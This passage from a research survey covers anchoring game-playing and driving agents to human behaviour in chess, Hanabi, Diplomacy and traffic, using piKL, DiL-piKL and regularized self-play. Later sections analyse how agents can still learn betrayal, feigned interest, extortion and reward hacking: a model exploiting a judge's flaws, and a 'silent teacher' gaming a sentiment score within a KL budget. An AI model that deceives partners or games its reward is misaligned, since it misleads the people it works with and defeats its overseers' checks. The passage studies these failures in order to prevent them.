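| c = 2 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| c = 1 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| c = 0.5 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

The gains in accuracy are small, though well outside the margin of error. More importantly, the agent became much stronger and slightly more human-like over most of this range. Further strength brought accuracy below that of the human model only at c = 0.5. Earlier researchers had found that search made predictions of human chess moves worse, but they had used a standard chess engine's settings.

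The improvement probably occurs because good players also look ahead. The gain was larger in slower games, where people have more time to think. For 1900-rated players, it was 0.8 percentage points when each player had three minutes for the whole game, and 2.2 points when each had fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move.

Later evidence came from games with people. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) built Allie, a chess agent that learned from 91 million human games. Allie predicts how long a person would think about each position and searches in proportion to that time, averaging 50 simulated continuations per move. The researchers tested several versions in 7,483 online games with 2,412 people. They wanted Allie to match each opponent's level, so they measured the gap between its performance and the opponent's rating.

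Without search, the average gap was 127 Elo points, mostly because Allie was too weak for experts. It scored only 11.1% against players rated above 2400. Searching equally at every move cut the average gap to 80 points, and searching in proportion to human thinking time cut it to 49. Allie predicted 55.9% of human moves correctly with either kind of search and 55.7% without. A little search can make an imitation agent as strong as the people it imitates without making it less human-like, at least in its choice of moves. Some players still complained that it blundered late in the game, although all of them knew they were playing a program, which may have influenced their judgement. Chess also has no cooperation, so we can't tell from these games whether staying close to human play makes an agent a better partner.

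In Go, KataGo's developers have offered a similar option since July 2024. According to KataGo's *Extra Networks* page, users can experiment with a network trained on human games to make the program play more like a human.

### Results in Hanabi

For Hanabi, Jacob and colleagues trained a human model on about 236,000 games from the website Board Game Arena. Before each move, their program samples hands that the agent might be holding and plays out the rest of the game many times for each action, with the human model playing both sides. The average result for each action is its value Q(a), which the agent uses in the formula for a single decision. The useful values of λ are much larger than in the other games because Hanabi scores run up to 25.

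With no penalty, the search predicted only 25.3% of human moves, compared with 63.6% for the human model. At λ = 10, it was about as accurate as the human model. When each agent played with a copy of itself, the human model averaged 8.81 points and the λ = 10 agent averaged 15.23. A much simpler change, having the human model always take its most likely action instead of drawing one at random, raised its average even more, to 19.72. Adding search at λ = 10 then raised it only to 21.98. Much of the human model's weakness evidently came from occasional unlikely moves, which are damaging in Hanabi.

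Some regularization also gave higher scores than none. When the agents drew their actions at random, two copies of an agent playing together averaged 23.11 points at λ = 0.5 and 20.23 with no penalty. Each copy assumes that its partner plays like the human model, and the penalty keeps that assumption closer to the truth. These self-play scores don't measure how well the agents play with people.

### Results in Diplomacy

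In no-press Diplomacy, the program draws up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player from the human model. A second network estimates how well each combination would turn out, and piKL-hedge then runs for 512 rounds. The table shows how each agent scored when one copy played six copies of the human model, and how one copy of the human model scored against six copies of the agent. An even share would be 14.3%. Regret matching, another search algorithm, has no penalty.

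| Agent | One agent against six human models | One human model against six agents |
|---|---|---|
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.1 | 21.1% | 8.3% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.01 | 44.2% | 2.5% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.001 | 52.7% | 1.8% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.0001 | 49.7% | 2.1% |
| piKL-hedge, λ = 0.00001 | 46.9% | 1.6% |
| Hedge | 46.5% | 1.5% |
| Regret matching | 46.2% | 1.4% |

Jacob and colleagues report that at λ = 0.1, the agent predicted human orders about as accurately as the human model did and scored 1.4 times as high. At λ = 0.001, it did better than both unregularized methods against the human models and predicted human orders about 6% more accurately than they did. Unlike in chess and Go, no setting clearly predicted people better than imitation alone.

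A small penalty can raise the agent's score, probably because it makes the agent's predictions of the other players more realistic while leaving it free to choose most of the good moves it finds. The predictions change because piKL-hedge applies the penalty to every simulated player. Ordinary hedge assumes that all six opponents search for the best reply, when in fact they play like people.

The advantage was smaller against more varied opponents. In another test, each of the seven seats went to an agent drawn at random from a pool of eight, some based on imitation and some on search. The λ = 0.001 agent averaged 32.9% and the regret-matching agent 31.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. At λ = 0.1, piKL-hedge averaged only 15.6%, while regret matching averaged 36.8% in the same pool. Staying very close to human play lowered the agent's score when some opponents were much stronger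 than the human model.

The high scores against the human model also call for caution, because that model was the agent's anchor and the source of the orders it considered. The agent was therefore playing opponents it could predict unusually well, and some of its success may have come from exploiting flaws in the simulator. The penalty limits this exploitation, but only weakly at λ = 0.001. A player rewarded on a scale from 0 to 1 loses only about 0.007 for always choosing an action that people take once in a thousand times.

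Using the same λ for everyone also forces a trade-off between modeling people realistically and playing well. A high value makes the agent play as weakly as people do, while a low value makes it expect people to play as well as it does. Bakhtin and colleagues later separated the agent's own λ from the one it assumes for other players in an extension called DiL-piKL, which they used to train Diplodocus, an agent that did play against people.

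## Responding to a human model without overfitting to it

An agent can usually do better with people by responding well to the way they play than by playing as they do. The simplest way to train such an agent is to freeze a model cloned from human play, use copies of it as all the other players, and use reinforcement learning to find the best response. This would be ideal if the model perfectly matched the people the agent will meet, but it doesn't, so the agent also learns to exploit mistakes that the model makes and people seldom do.

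### How a best response goes wrong

Suppose a Diplomacy agent can attack a neighbour's supply centre. The attack adds 0.05 to the agent's expected score if the neighbour has left the centre undefended and subtracts 0.01 otherwise, so it helps on average only if the neighbour leaves the centre undefended more than one time in six. An agent trained against a clone of human players that does so 20% of the time learns to attack, because attacking gains 0.2 × 0.05 − 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.002 on average. But if people leave the centre undefended only 5% of the time, the same attack loses an average of 0.007 against them.

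A clone's blunders also distort the agent's estimates of positions. In Diplomacy, a stalemate line is a chain of provinces that the defenders can hold indefinitely if they give the right orders every turn. A clone sometimes gets the orders wrong, so an agent that practises against clones may learn that it can break such lines. Bakhtin and colleagues single out stalemate lines as a case where an agent needs to expect accurate play.

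The agent may also gain from the clone's arbitrary reactions to situations missing from the recorded games. In Hanabi, for example, an odd hint that would confuse a person might lead the clone to play the right card. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* reports that an unregularized best response to a Hanabi clone averaged 23.19 points when paired with the clone, while two copies of the clone averaged only 19.72. The researchers suspect overfitting because the score is so high for such a weak partner.

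### Expecting players of different types

Bakhtin and colleagues' solution is distributional-lambda piKL, or DiL-piKL. As in piKL, the agent simulates the current turn many times before it acts. But it draws a new regularization strength, λ, for each player in each round of simulation, instead of giving every player the same one. A player with λ = 0.1 stays fairly close to the human model, while one with λ = 0.0001 plays almost entirely to maximize its reward. The researchers call these different kinds of player "types".

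In the earlier example, the human model has the neighbour leave the supply centre undefended 20% of the time. If doing so lowers the neighbour's payoff by 0.05 on average, the piKL formula implies that a player with λ = 0.1 leaves it undefended 13% of the time, one with λ = 0.01 about 0.2% of the time, and players with a much lower λ almost never. If λ is equally likely to be 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001, the average is 3.3%, and attacking is no longer worthwhile.

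A single λ of about 0.025 would give the same average but assign a lower probability to serious mistakes. For a mistake that loses the neighbour 0.10, the probability would be 0.5% with the single λ and 2.1% with the mixture, which allows for some players being careless even when a lot is at stake.

The agent's own λ doesn't have to match what it expects of others. The two choices together cover several familiar methods.

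| λ expected of other players | Agent's own λ | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very high | Very high | Imitation of people |
| Very high | Zero | Best response to the clone |
| Zero | Zero | Ordinary equilibrium search |
| A mixture | Very low | DiL-piKL as Diplodocus uses it |

Diplodocus models the other players as having a λ of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 with equal probability, but it chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. The simulated opponents respond as if the agent's λ also came from that mixture, since real opponents wouldn't know its actual value. On the first turn, the agent instead uses λ = 0.01 and models the other players with values between 0.01 and about 0.32, which makes its openings more varied and more like people's.

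After the first turn, the penalty is too small to restrict the agent's choice much. Regularization influences the agent's play mainly by shaping what it expects others to do and how it values the resulting positions. It also affects which orders the agent considers, because the search chooses from up to 30 candidates proposed by a network that learned from both human-like and more ruthless types.

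### Training Diplodocus

Diplodocus learned by playing against itself with this search. Its networks began as copies of a human model trained on about 46,000 online games, using only the moves of players in the top half of the ratings. On every turn of self-play, DiL-piKL computed how the seven players were likely to act. A value network then adjusted its estimate V(s) of the position s towards

r + γ Σ σ(a) V(f(s, a)).

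Here r is any immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, a is one combination of all the players' orders, σ(a) is the probability the search assigns to a, and f(s, a) is the position that follows. Because σ comes from DiL-piKL, V reflects opponents who play like humans but make fewer serious mistakes. If σ came from the clone, V would include gains from all the clone's blunders.

The researchers trained two versions of Diplodocus, one with λ values of 0.01 and 0.1 (Diplodocus-High) and one with 0.0001 and 0.1 (Diplodocus-Low). They trained BRBot the same way, except that one player in each game had no penalty and the other six followed the clone. DORA, the self-play agent described earlier, started with random networks and used no human data.

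Bakhtin and colleagues found that DiL-piKL search made little or no difference to the score of an agent whose networks had only imitated people, but greatly improved agents that had also trained with DiL-piKL. Unlike the unregularized self-play agents, Diplodocus-High became much stronger during training while still predicting human orders well.

### The tournament with people

Bakhtin and colleagues tested four agents in 200 games of no-press Diplomacy with 62 people, from beginners to experts. Each agent played 50 games, each with six people. The players knew that one of their opponents was a program but not which one. They received an hourly wage instead of prizes, which gave them less reason to collude. Games ended at a random time to keep them to a few hours, but a contractor ended many of the first 80 or so too early.

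The table also gives the results of a separate test, in which programs filled all seven seats. An even share in either test would be about 14.3%. The ranks are based on Elo ratings among the 43 participants who played at least five games, and the margins are one standard error.

| Agent | Score with people | Rank | Score with other programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 27% ± 4% | 1 | 28% ± 1% |
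| Diplodocus-Low | 26% ± 4% | 3 | 29% ± 1% |
| BRBot | 23% ± 4% | 6 | 18% ± 1% |
| DORA | 13% ± 3% | 32 | 13% ± 1% |

Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than anyone who played more than two games. The best-ranked person came second, with an average of 25% over 13 games. The researchers acknowledge that the margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players, or clearly better than BRBot. Diplodocus-High leads BRBot by four points, but the standard error of that difference is nearly six. Its 14-point lead over DORA is much harder to attribute to chance.

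The test with other programs separates Diplodocus from BRBot much more clearly, but the choice of opponents probably favoured Diplodocus. Five of the eight opponents in the pool also used DiL-piKL, so they behaved much as Diplodocus's model of other players predicted. We can be fairly confident that an agent needs human data to do well in this game with people, but the evidence for DiL-piKL over a plain best response comes more from tests with programs.

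### What three experts thought

The researchers also asked three expert players to review the agents' tournament games. Each expert received seven games by each agent, one for every country on the board, and was not told which agent had played them. No two experts saw the same games.

All three experts chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which version. The first and third preferred Diplodocus-Low, which the first called "exceptional". The second preferred Diplodocus-High and called Diplodocus-Low "very weak". The first ranked BRBot slightly above Diplodocus-High. That expert described Diplodocus-High as practical, boring and not much interested in cooperation, while the second praised its restraint towards weak allies. With seven games per agent, some of this disagreement may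 come from which games each expert saw.

People may prefer an agent as a partner without trusting it. The first expert wanted to work with Diplodocus-Low partly because its changes of alliance seemed predictable, and so "potentially exploitable". The same expert noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes abandoning one before benefiting from it.

The first expert said BRBot was "hyperactively" trying to show every other player that it wanted to work with them, yet still attacked them when it had the chance. The expert found this "a little duplicitous" and thought it unlikely to work repeatedly. An agent might behave this way if it had learned which friendly gestures make a clone easier to attack. But the other two experts saw random or nonsensical offers of support, some of which gave the other player an advantage. A flaw in the simulator would explain those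 offers at least as well as a deliberate strategy would, and nobody measured how much BRBot gained from its gestures.

The anonymous format may also have made betrayal less risky. In ordinary play, people learn who keeps alliances and choose their partners accordingly, but tournament players couldn't hold a betrayal in one game against the same opponent in the next. They also couldn't exchange messages, unlike players in games with Cicero, a related agent that negotiates in English.

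### A three-part method for Hanabi

Overfitting to the clone is also a problem in Hanabi, and *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* presents a method meant to reduce it at three points.

The first step is to improve the human model. The researchers started with a clone trained on about 240,000 online games and let it search before each move, with a penalty, weighted by λ, for departing from the clone's own play. They drew λ from ranges centred on 1, 2, 5 and 10 to represent players of different skill, and generated 250,000 new games. They then trained a new model on those games, with λ as an input. In self-play, this model averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points, depending on λ, so it can stand in for stronger players than the clone can.

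Next, they trained a best response to the improved model. Ordinary reinforcement learning would choose the action with the highest expected score, Q(a). Their agent instead chooses the action that maximizes

Q(a) + λ ln τ(a),

where τ is the original clone and λ is 0.1. Suppose people take one action half the time and another one time in a hundred. The rarer action must then be worth at least 0.39 points more before the agent will choose it. This makes little difference to important decisions, but it keeps the agent from choosing strange moves for a tiny advantage that may exist only with the simulated partner.

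The third part operates during the game. People can still lead the agent into situations that its training didn't cover, where its network may choose a disastrous move. The agent therefore simulates the likely results of each move before acting. This time, it uses a high λ of 2 and stays close to its own trained policy instead of the clone, so the search usually overrides that policy only when it finds a serious mistake.

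The researchers compared this agent with the plain best response in games with 56 people. Each person played one game with each agent and one with a human expert who had spent more than 500 hours on Hanabi. They couldn't chat, and they didn't know who their partner was. A team that lost all three lives scored zero.

| Players | With a human expert | With the plain best response | With the three-part agent |
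|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |

The remaining two players were newcomers. The overall difference between the two agents is far too small to be significant. The researchers conclude that their agent did better than the human experts, but the evidence for this is not strong either, since the standard errors are about 1.3 and 1.5 points. Experts did much better with each other than with either agent, probably because they knew the same conventions. The experts mostly play on other websites, so the training data may contain few games like theirs.

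In a second experiment, experts played up to 20 games, alternating between the two agents. They knew which agent they were playing with and earned 60 cents per point. They averaged 22.23 points over 113 games with the three-part agent and 21.21 over 111 games with the plain best response (p = 0.097). They reached the maximum of 25 in 32% of games with the three-part agent and 23% with the plain best response (p = 0.058). Both results favour the three-part agent, but neither reaches the usual threshold for significance. The researchers had no budget to test the three parts separately, so we can't tell which of them helped.

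### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

Tests like these are expensive and hard to repeat, so in 2025 Dizdarević and colleagues set up a public challenge in which simulated people replace human partners in Hanabi. They trained clones on their large collection of human games, then improved the clones through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the originals. The improvement was greatest in three-player games, where teams of clones scored zero about 71% of the time, compared with 0.27% for teams of the improved models.

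Entrants can train on 3,079 of the human games. They must register in advance, and they get a single run of 1,000 games with the simulated people. The organizers keep the simulated people on their own server so that nobody can train against them. The table gives the first results for two-player games.

| Method | Human games used | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | None | 21.04 |
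| Best response to a clone | 1,858 | 19.41 |
| Fictitious co-play | None | 14.01 |
| Other-play | None | 13.91 |
| Regularized self-play | 1,858 | 12.76 |
| Clone alone | 1,858 | 2.12 |

The best method used no human data. Regularized self-play did poorly, probably because its anchor policy, a clone trained on 1,858 games, could barely play. A plain best response did much better with the same data, although the two agents also had different network designs. In three-player games, regularized self-play did better, scoring 14.03 points to the best response's 11.89.

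A best response to a clone trained on the full dataset averaged 22.59 points in the two-player game, close to the 22.76 that the simulated people averaged with each other. This doesn't show that enough data removes the overfitting problem, because the simulated people came from the same games as the clone. They may share many of its flaws, and a best response could gain from those flaws in the test as well. Dizdarević and colleagues checked that the simulated people hint about as often as real players and choose the same move as them 63% of the time in two-player games. They haven't yet had real people play with the simulated ones, which they describe as the ultimate test.

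### Driving with a small amount of human data

Regularization seems to need much less human data in driving. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, trained simulated drivers through self-play with a small penalty for departing from a human model built from 30 minutes of recorded driving. In 10,000 unfamiliar traffic scenes, agents trained by ordinary self-play collided 8.9% of the time when the other cars were copies of themselves and 27.3% of the time when the other cars followed recorded human paths. For the regularized agents, the rates were 6.4% and 14.7%. They also kept more distance from other cars and drove more like the people in the recordings.

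Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, used a much faster simulator to find out how much human data such an agent needs. Each agent trained on the equivalent of about 63 years of simulated driving. It earned 1 for reaching its destination and lost 1 for colliding or leaving the road. The reward did not depend on lanes, speed or giving way, so agents could learn those habits only from self-play or the human model. The table gives results with other road users following recorded paths. The imitation model in the last row had little reinforcement learning in simulated traffic.

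| Training | Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| Regularized self-play | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Regularized self-play | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| Regularized self-play | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Regularized self-play | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 1.1% |

The human data mainly made the agents safer around others. Thirty minutes of data cut at-fault collisions by about two-thirds, and more data added little. The remaining collisions were also milder. Only 2.0% involved a change in speed of more than 15 miles per hour, compared with 23.3% for the unregularized agent. However, regularized agents left the road more often. With 30 minutes of data, they reached their destination without a collision or road departure 96.8% of the time, almost the same as the 96.7% for self-play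 alone.

Regularization also made the agents more patient. The unregularized agents reached their destinations in an average of 38 time steps, while the regularized ones took 64, followed other cars at a greater distance and gave way at junctions. Self-play encourages haste because discounting later rewards makes an early arrival worth more, whereas people usually just want to arrive on time.

Agents can overfit to recordings of people as well as to clones. When Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents against the recorded drivers, at-fault collisions with those drivers fell to between 0.2% and 0.3%. But these agents did worse with copies of themselves than agents trained through self-play did. Recordings never react, so an agent trained only with them has no experience of drivers who respond to it.

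The same limitation affects the tests. A recorded car stays on its path even if the agent cuts in front of it, whereas a real driver would often brake. Aggressive driving could therefore cause fewer collisions with people than with recordings, and let the agent gain time by making them brake. The researchers also used simple rule-based cars that react, but nobody has yet tested these agents with live drivers. In the 200 hardest scenes, the regularized agents' at-fault collision rate rose to between 2.1% and 2.8%.

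*SPACeR* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a large pretrained driving model as the anchor. Its agents drove more realistically than those from earlier self-play methods, and were about 50 times smaller and 10 times faster than leading imitation models. But a large anchor takes a lot of compute to run during training, and Cornelisse and colleagues' results suggest that a small one can be enough to reduce collisions.

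Half an hour of human data helps much more in driving than nearly 2,000 games do in Hanabi, perhaps because the driving agent needs to learn less from the data. An agent with a clear reward for safety can learn most of driving by itself and take its speed and spacing from the human model. A Hanabi agent has to know what a hint means to its partner, and a weak clone can teach it the wrong meaning.

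### Rewarding the norms behind human behaviour

A human model records what people do, including behaviour that doesn't work well. In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) try to identify what makes some interactions go better than others and build that into the agent.

Researchers had 96 people play a game in which a pedestrian and a car approach the same crossing. The players control only their speed. Each starts with 50 points and loses some for speeding up or slowing down, and the first to cross gains 50. If they collide, the driver's score becomes −100 and the pedestrian's −150. The researchers compared successful and unsuccessful crossings in 3,456 games and found that the successful ones became predictable early, with one player clearly going first and the other giving way. The player with the better starting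 position or speed usually went first.

They used a network to estimate the chances of the car going first, the pedestrian going first or a collision, and measured predictability by the entropy of those estimates. For the second feature, they gave each player an angle from 0° (selfish) to 90° (altruistic), based on how the players' progress compared. In good crossings, the two angles added up to about 90°. The sum was lower when both players pushed ahead and higher when both held back.

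The researchers put these norms into a language model's instructions and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. In games with 24 new people, pairs made up of a person and this agent scored nearly four times as much as pairs made up of a person and an agent whose instructions only described the game. They also scored 43% more than pairs of people had in the first experiment. The people's own scores were higher with this agent than with any of the others, so its gains did not come at their expense.

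Imitation alone did less well, at least when programs played each other. An agent trained only on the best human crossings did even worse than agents trained on more mixed examples. The researchers suggest this was because its training examples never showed how people recover when a crossing starts badly.

Yang and colleagues also turned the norms into rewards for reinforcement learning. To an ordinary reward for the agent's own success, they added

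0.010 × ΔW/100 − 0.010 × max(0, E − 5.27) − 0.020 × |S − 90|/90.

W is the two players' combined expected score, ΔW is the change in W, E is the uncertainty accumulated so far, and S is the sum of the players' angles. In training, the estimated probability of a collision settled at about 5% with these terms and 15% without them. In games with nine other programs, the new agent had the highest individual score and the highest combined score. The agent without these terms scored fairly well individually, but its gains came mostly from its partner's losses.

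The norms may not explain all of this improvement. The researchers also doubled the penalty for a likely collision, and the combined score directly rewards the agent for helping its partner. They tested these reinforcement learning agents only with other programs.

The added terms also don't require the agent to take turns. If it always goes first and its partner always gives way, the outcome is predictable, the two angles can still add up to 90°, and the combined score is no lower than if they swapped places. The agent earns more reward for itself by going first, so it still has an incentive never to yield.

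## Which exploits each method removes and which it leaves

Other-play removes tactics that rely on labels, training with a varied population removes tactics that fail with most partners, and a KL penalty discourages tactics that people seldom use. None of the three methods takes into account whether a tactic is honest. Some forms of deception don't rely on labels, work on most people and are common among them, so an agent can learn them under all three methods.

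### What each method filters out

Other-play stops negotiating agents from using item names as a private code, but it doesn't stop them from feigning interest in items they don't want, because that tactic works whatever the items are called. Hu and colleagues designed the method for games where the aim is to "coordinate with, not trick" a partner, so it didn't have to prevent deception.

A varied population makes a tactic unprofitable if too few partners fall for it, unless the agent can tell its partners apart. Agents can learn to tell them apart without any special design. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained agents to play 100 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The partners were simple programs with different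 probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent was not told which program it faced, but it learned to identify it from its moves and switch to the best response within the same game.

This adaptability made the agent exploitable. When the researchers froze it and trained a second agent against it, the second learned to extort the first by steering it into cooperating on unfair terms. But when two extorting agents trained together, they pushed each other towards cooperation. Agents that trained with a mixture of simple programs and other learners also ended up cooperating, while those that trained only with another learner ended up defecting. Varied partners can therefore make agents more cooperative, but here the cooperation depended on partners that could learn to extort in return. A person who simply adapts to an agent could be extorted in much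 the same way as the frozen agent.

An agent can also learn to exploit a weakness only if its training population has that weakness. Simulated cooks don't feel guilty, so an agent that practises only with them can't learn that guilt trips work. This protection is accidental, and it weakens as designers make simulated partners more like people.

The KL penalty for always taking an action is λ ln(1/τ), where τ is the human model's probability for that action. The penalty is 0.69λ for a tactic that people use half the time and 6.9λ for one they use once in a thousand times. If people take two actions equally often, the agent's preference between them depends only on their rewards, a point *GARDO* (2025) makes about image generators. For example, if people make an honest offer and a misleading one equally often, and the misleading one earns 0.05 more, an agent with λ = 0.01 will make the misleading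 offer about 148 times as often as the honest one.

The table shows what happens to tactics that don't depend on labels. The examples are plausible guesses, since nobody has measured how often most of these tactics work or how often people use them.

| | People often use it | People rarely use it |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on most people** | All three methods leave it. Example: feigning interest in an item to trade it away later | Only a strong KL penalty suppresses it. Example: working out a person's biases from a long record of their choices and playing on them |
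| **Works on few people** | A population removes it, unless the agent can recognize those few. Example: claiming that another buyer is waiting | Either a population or a strong KL penalty can remove it. Example: opening with "I agree" and then making a counter-offer |

The DiL-piKL method of Bakhtin and colleagues also removes some exploits of human mistakes, but it is less likely to remove those in which each partner loses only a little. In the earlier example of the undefended supply centre, the mixture of player types lowered the expected rate of a mistake from 20% to 3.3%. If the neighbour lost only 0.002 from the mistake instead of 0.05, the rate would fall only to about 10%.

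### How far a penalty reduces betrayal

Suppose people in a position betray an ally 10% of the time, and betrayal would raise the agent's expected score by 0.2. The piKL formula multiplies the human odds of betrayal, 1 to 9, by exp(0.2/λ). At λ = 0.1 this factor is about 7.4, so the odds become 7.4 to 9 and the agent betrays the ally 45% of the time. The last column of the table shows the result for a betrayal that would raise the score by the same amount but that people commit only once in a thousand times.

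| Regularization strength | Agent's rate if people betray 10% of the time | Agent's rate if people betray 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 | 12% | 0.12% |
| λ = 0.1 | 45% | 0.7% |
| λ = 0.01 | Almost always | Almost always |

At λ = 0.1, the penalty keeps the rare betrayal rare but lets the common one become more than four times as frequent. At λ = 0.01, rarity hardly matters, because the agent will accept up to 20 nats of divergence from human play for a gain of 0.2, and even the rare betrayal requires only 6.9. As long as betrayal increases the agent's reward, no value of λ brings the agent's rate below the human rate.

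After the first turn, Diplodocus chooses its own orders with λ = 0.0001. The penalty for an order that people choose once in a thousand times is then only 0.0007, on a scale where an outright win is worth 1. A theorem by Jacob and colleagues limits a piKL agent's distance from its anchor to the range of possible rewards divided by λ, which here is 10,000 nats. An agent that always chose the once-in-a-thousand order would be only 6.9 nats away, so the theorem doesn't rule out even that behavior. If Diplodocus keeps an alliance, it almost certainly does so because it expects to gain.

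A penalty can also fail to stop a language model from exploiting a flawed reward. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained a model on scores from another model that acted as a judge. Scores from a stronger judge showed that the trained model exploited the first judge's flaws to a similar extent with no penalty and with penalty weights from 0.001 to 0.1. These weights aren't directly comparable to λ in Diplomacy, because the rewards are on a different scale.

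### Staying close to an imitator of a trusted person

The argument so far assumes an accurate human model. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, show that an agent can stay close to an imitator of a trusted person without staying close to that person. Suppose the person never lies, but an imitator trained on limited data gives lying a probability of 1% because the data don't rule it out. The divergence from the person to the imitator is 0.01 nats. An agent that lies 5% of the time has a divergence of 0.04 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite because the person never lies.

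An imitator has most reason to be uncertain in new situations. The paper's main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how the person behaves and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. For any event that hasn't happened yet, each hypothesis has a twin that predicts the same behaviour until the event and reward-maximizing behaviour afterwards. The person's record can't favour either one, because the two have made identical predictions so far. The twin has a longer program and so starts with less weight, but if the extra instructions take n bits, it has at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original.

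The agent can therefore wait for the event and then earn almost the maximum reward while staying within a fixed distance of the imitator. This distance depends on the length of the program needed to describe the reward, the event and a number related to the agent's target, not on what the trusted person would have done. If the extra instructions took 100 bits, the change in behavior would add at most about 69 nats to the distance in total. The resulting penalty would be at most about 6.9 in reward at λ = 0.1, more than a whole game of Diplomacy is worth, but only 0.007 at λ = 0.0001.

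More data helps very little. As time passes, the simplest events that have not yet happened become more complex, which increases the penalty for the switch. But Cohen and colleagues prove that this complexity grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

Nobody can build this ideal imitator, so the researchers also tested a real language model, Mixtral. They trained an agent to play a teacher talking to a student played by Mixtral. A second model scored how positive the student's replies were, and the agent received that score as its reward. The agent's total divergence from Mixtral could not exceed 10 or 20 nats per conversation.

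With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then sent empty replies, which the scoring model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each. Most of the divergence from Mixtral came at the start, since Mixtral soon gave further silence a higher probability. With 10 nats, the teacher used almost its whole budget trying to do the same and partly succeeded. A budget of 10 nats is roughly enough to do something Mixtral would do once in 22,000 conversations. The researchers doubt that even that small a share of real teachers would stay silent when a student says something like "I didn't want to bother you."

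Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original Mixtral teacher above the 20-nat agent 89% of the time and above the 10-nat agent 85% of the time. In longer conversations with the same total budget, the 10-nat agent was silent about as often as in shorter ones, and the 20-nat agent was silent more often. An agent's behaviour can therefore change completely even when its average divergence per word is small.

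The experiment tested silence rather than manipulation, and the student was not a person. It also leaves part of the theory untested, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to maximizing reward. Still, it shows that an agent can use a modest KL budget to switch to behaviour that people would rarely choose. If deception works the same way, a KL penalty may fail to exclude even some tactics that people don't use.

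Later replies have come mostly from online discussion. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter objected that keeping an AI close to human behaviour works only until someone wants it to do what people can't. Another compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a classifier, and suggested checking whether a summary of the conversation looks normal, in addition to checking the individual words. Checking summaries might catch a silent teacher, but ordinary human deception would look normal in summary too. In another LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, a commenter argued that the penalty keeps sentences natural but does little to constrain long-term plans. The post itself, however, suggests that training methods that limit changes to the policy make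 bizarre solutions less likely.

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It gives each action the lowest probability assigned by any sufficiently plausible hypothesis, and with the remaining probability it asks a person for help. If three such hypotheses put the chance of lying at 5%, 1% and zero, it uses zero. With high probability, this imitator never overestimates how likely the trusted person is to do something, so an agent that stays close to the imitator also stays close to the person. Requests for help should become rare over time, but nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator efficiently. The method also excludes only what the trusted person never does, so if that person sometimes bluffs, the agent may bluff too.

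### Changing the partners: retaliation

People punish betrayal, so an agent trained with accurate models of them might learn that betraying them isn't worthwhile. In the earlier example, suppose retaliation reduces the agent's gain by 0.3 and half of its victims retaliate. The average gain from betrayal falls from 0.2 to 0.05, and an agent with λ = 0.1 betrays 15% of the time instead of 45%. At λ = 0.01, it still betrays 94% of the time. If every victim retaliates, the agent loses 0.1 on average by betraying, so it betrays 4% of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost never at λ = 0.01.

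In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) tested retaliation among Diplomacy agents that could agree on their next moves. Agents that broke agreements won almost three times as often as those that always kept them. When most of the other agents retaliated, simple betrayers won less often than agents that kept their word. But an agent that optimized its betrayals learned to break agreements very rarely and kept a slight advantage. Retaliating also hurt the agents that did it, so they might learn to stop.

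Retaliation works only if the victim notices the betrayal and has a chance to respond. In Diplomacy, a broken agreement becomes obvious as soon as the players reveal their orders. But a negotiator who feigns interest in a book may never be found out, and a betrayal on the last turn of a game leaves no time for revenge. Training with realistic partners can teach an agent to avoid the betrayals that people punish, but it also lets the agent learn which ones people fail to notice.

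### Changing the anchor: honest examples

Designers could train the human model only on honest play. If this anchor gave betrayal a probability of exactly zero, the agent would never betray. But a neural network would probably give betrayal a small chance. If that chance were one in a thousand, the agent would betray 0.7% of the time at λ = 0.1 and almost always at λ = 0.01. An honest anchor therefore needs either a strong penalty, which may weaken the agent's play, or a ban on actions that the anchor considers very unlikely.

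The agent could still use an ordinary human model to predict other players, so it wouldn't have to assume that they were honest. Deciding which examples are honest is harder. The *Deal or No Deal?* dialogues come with each player's private values, so researchers could look for requests for items that were worthless to the player asking, but most records of real negotiations don't show what people wanted.

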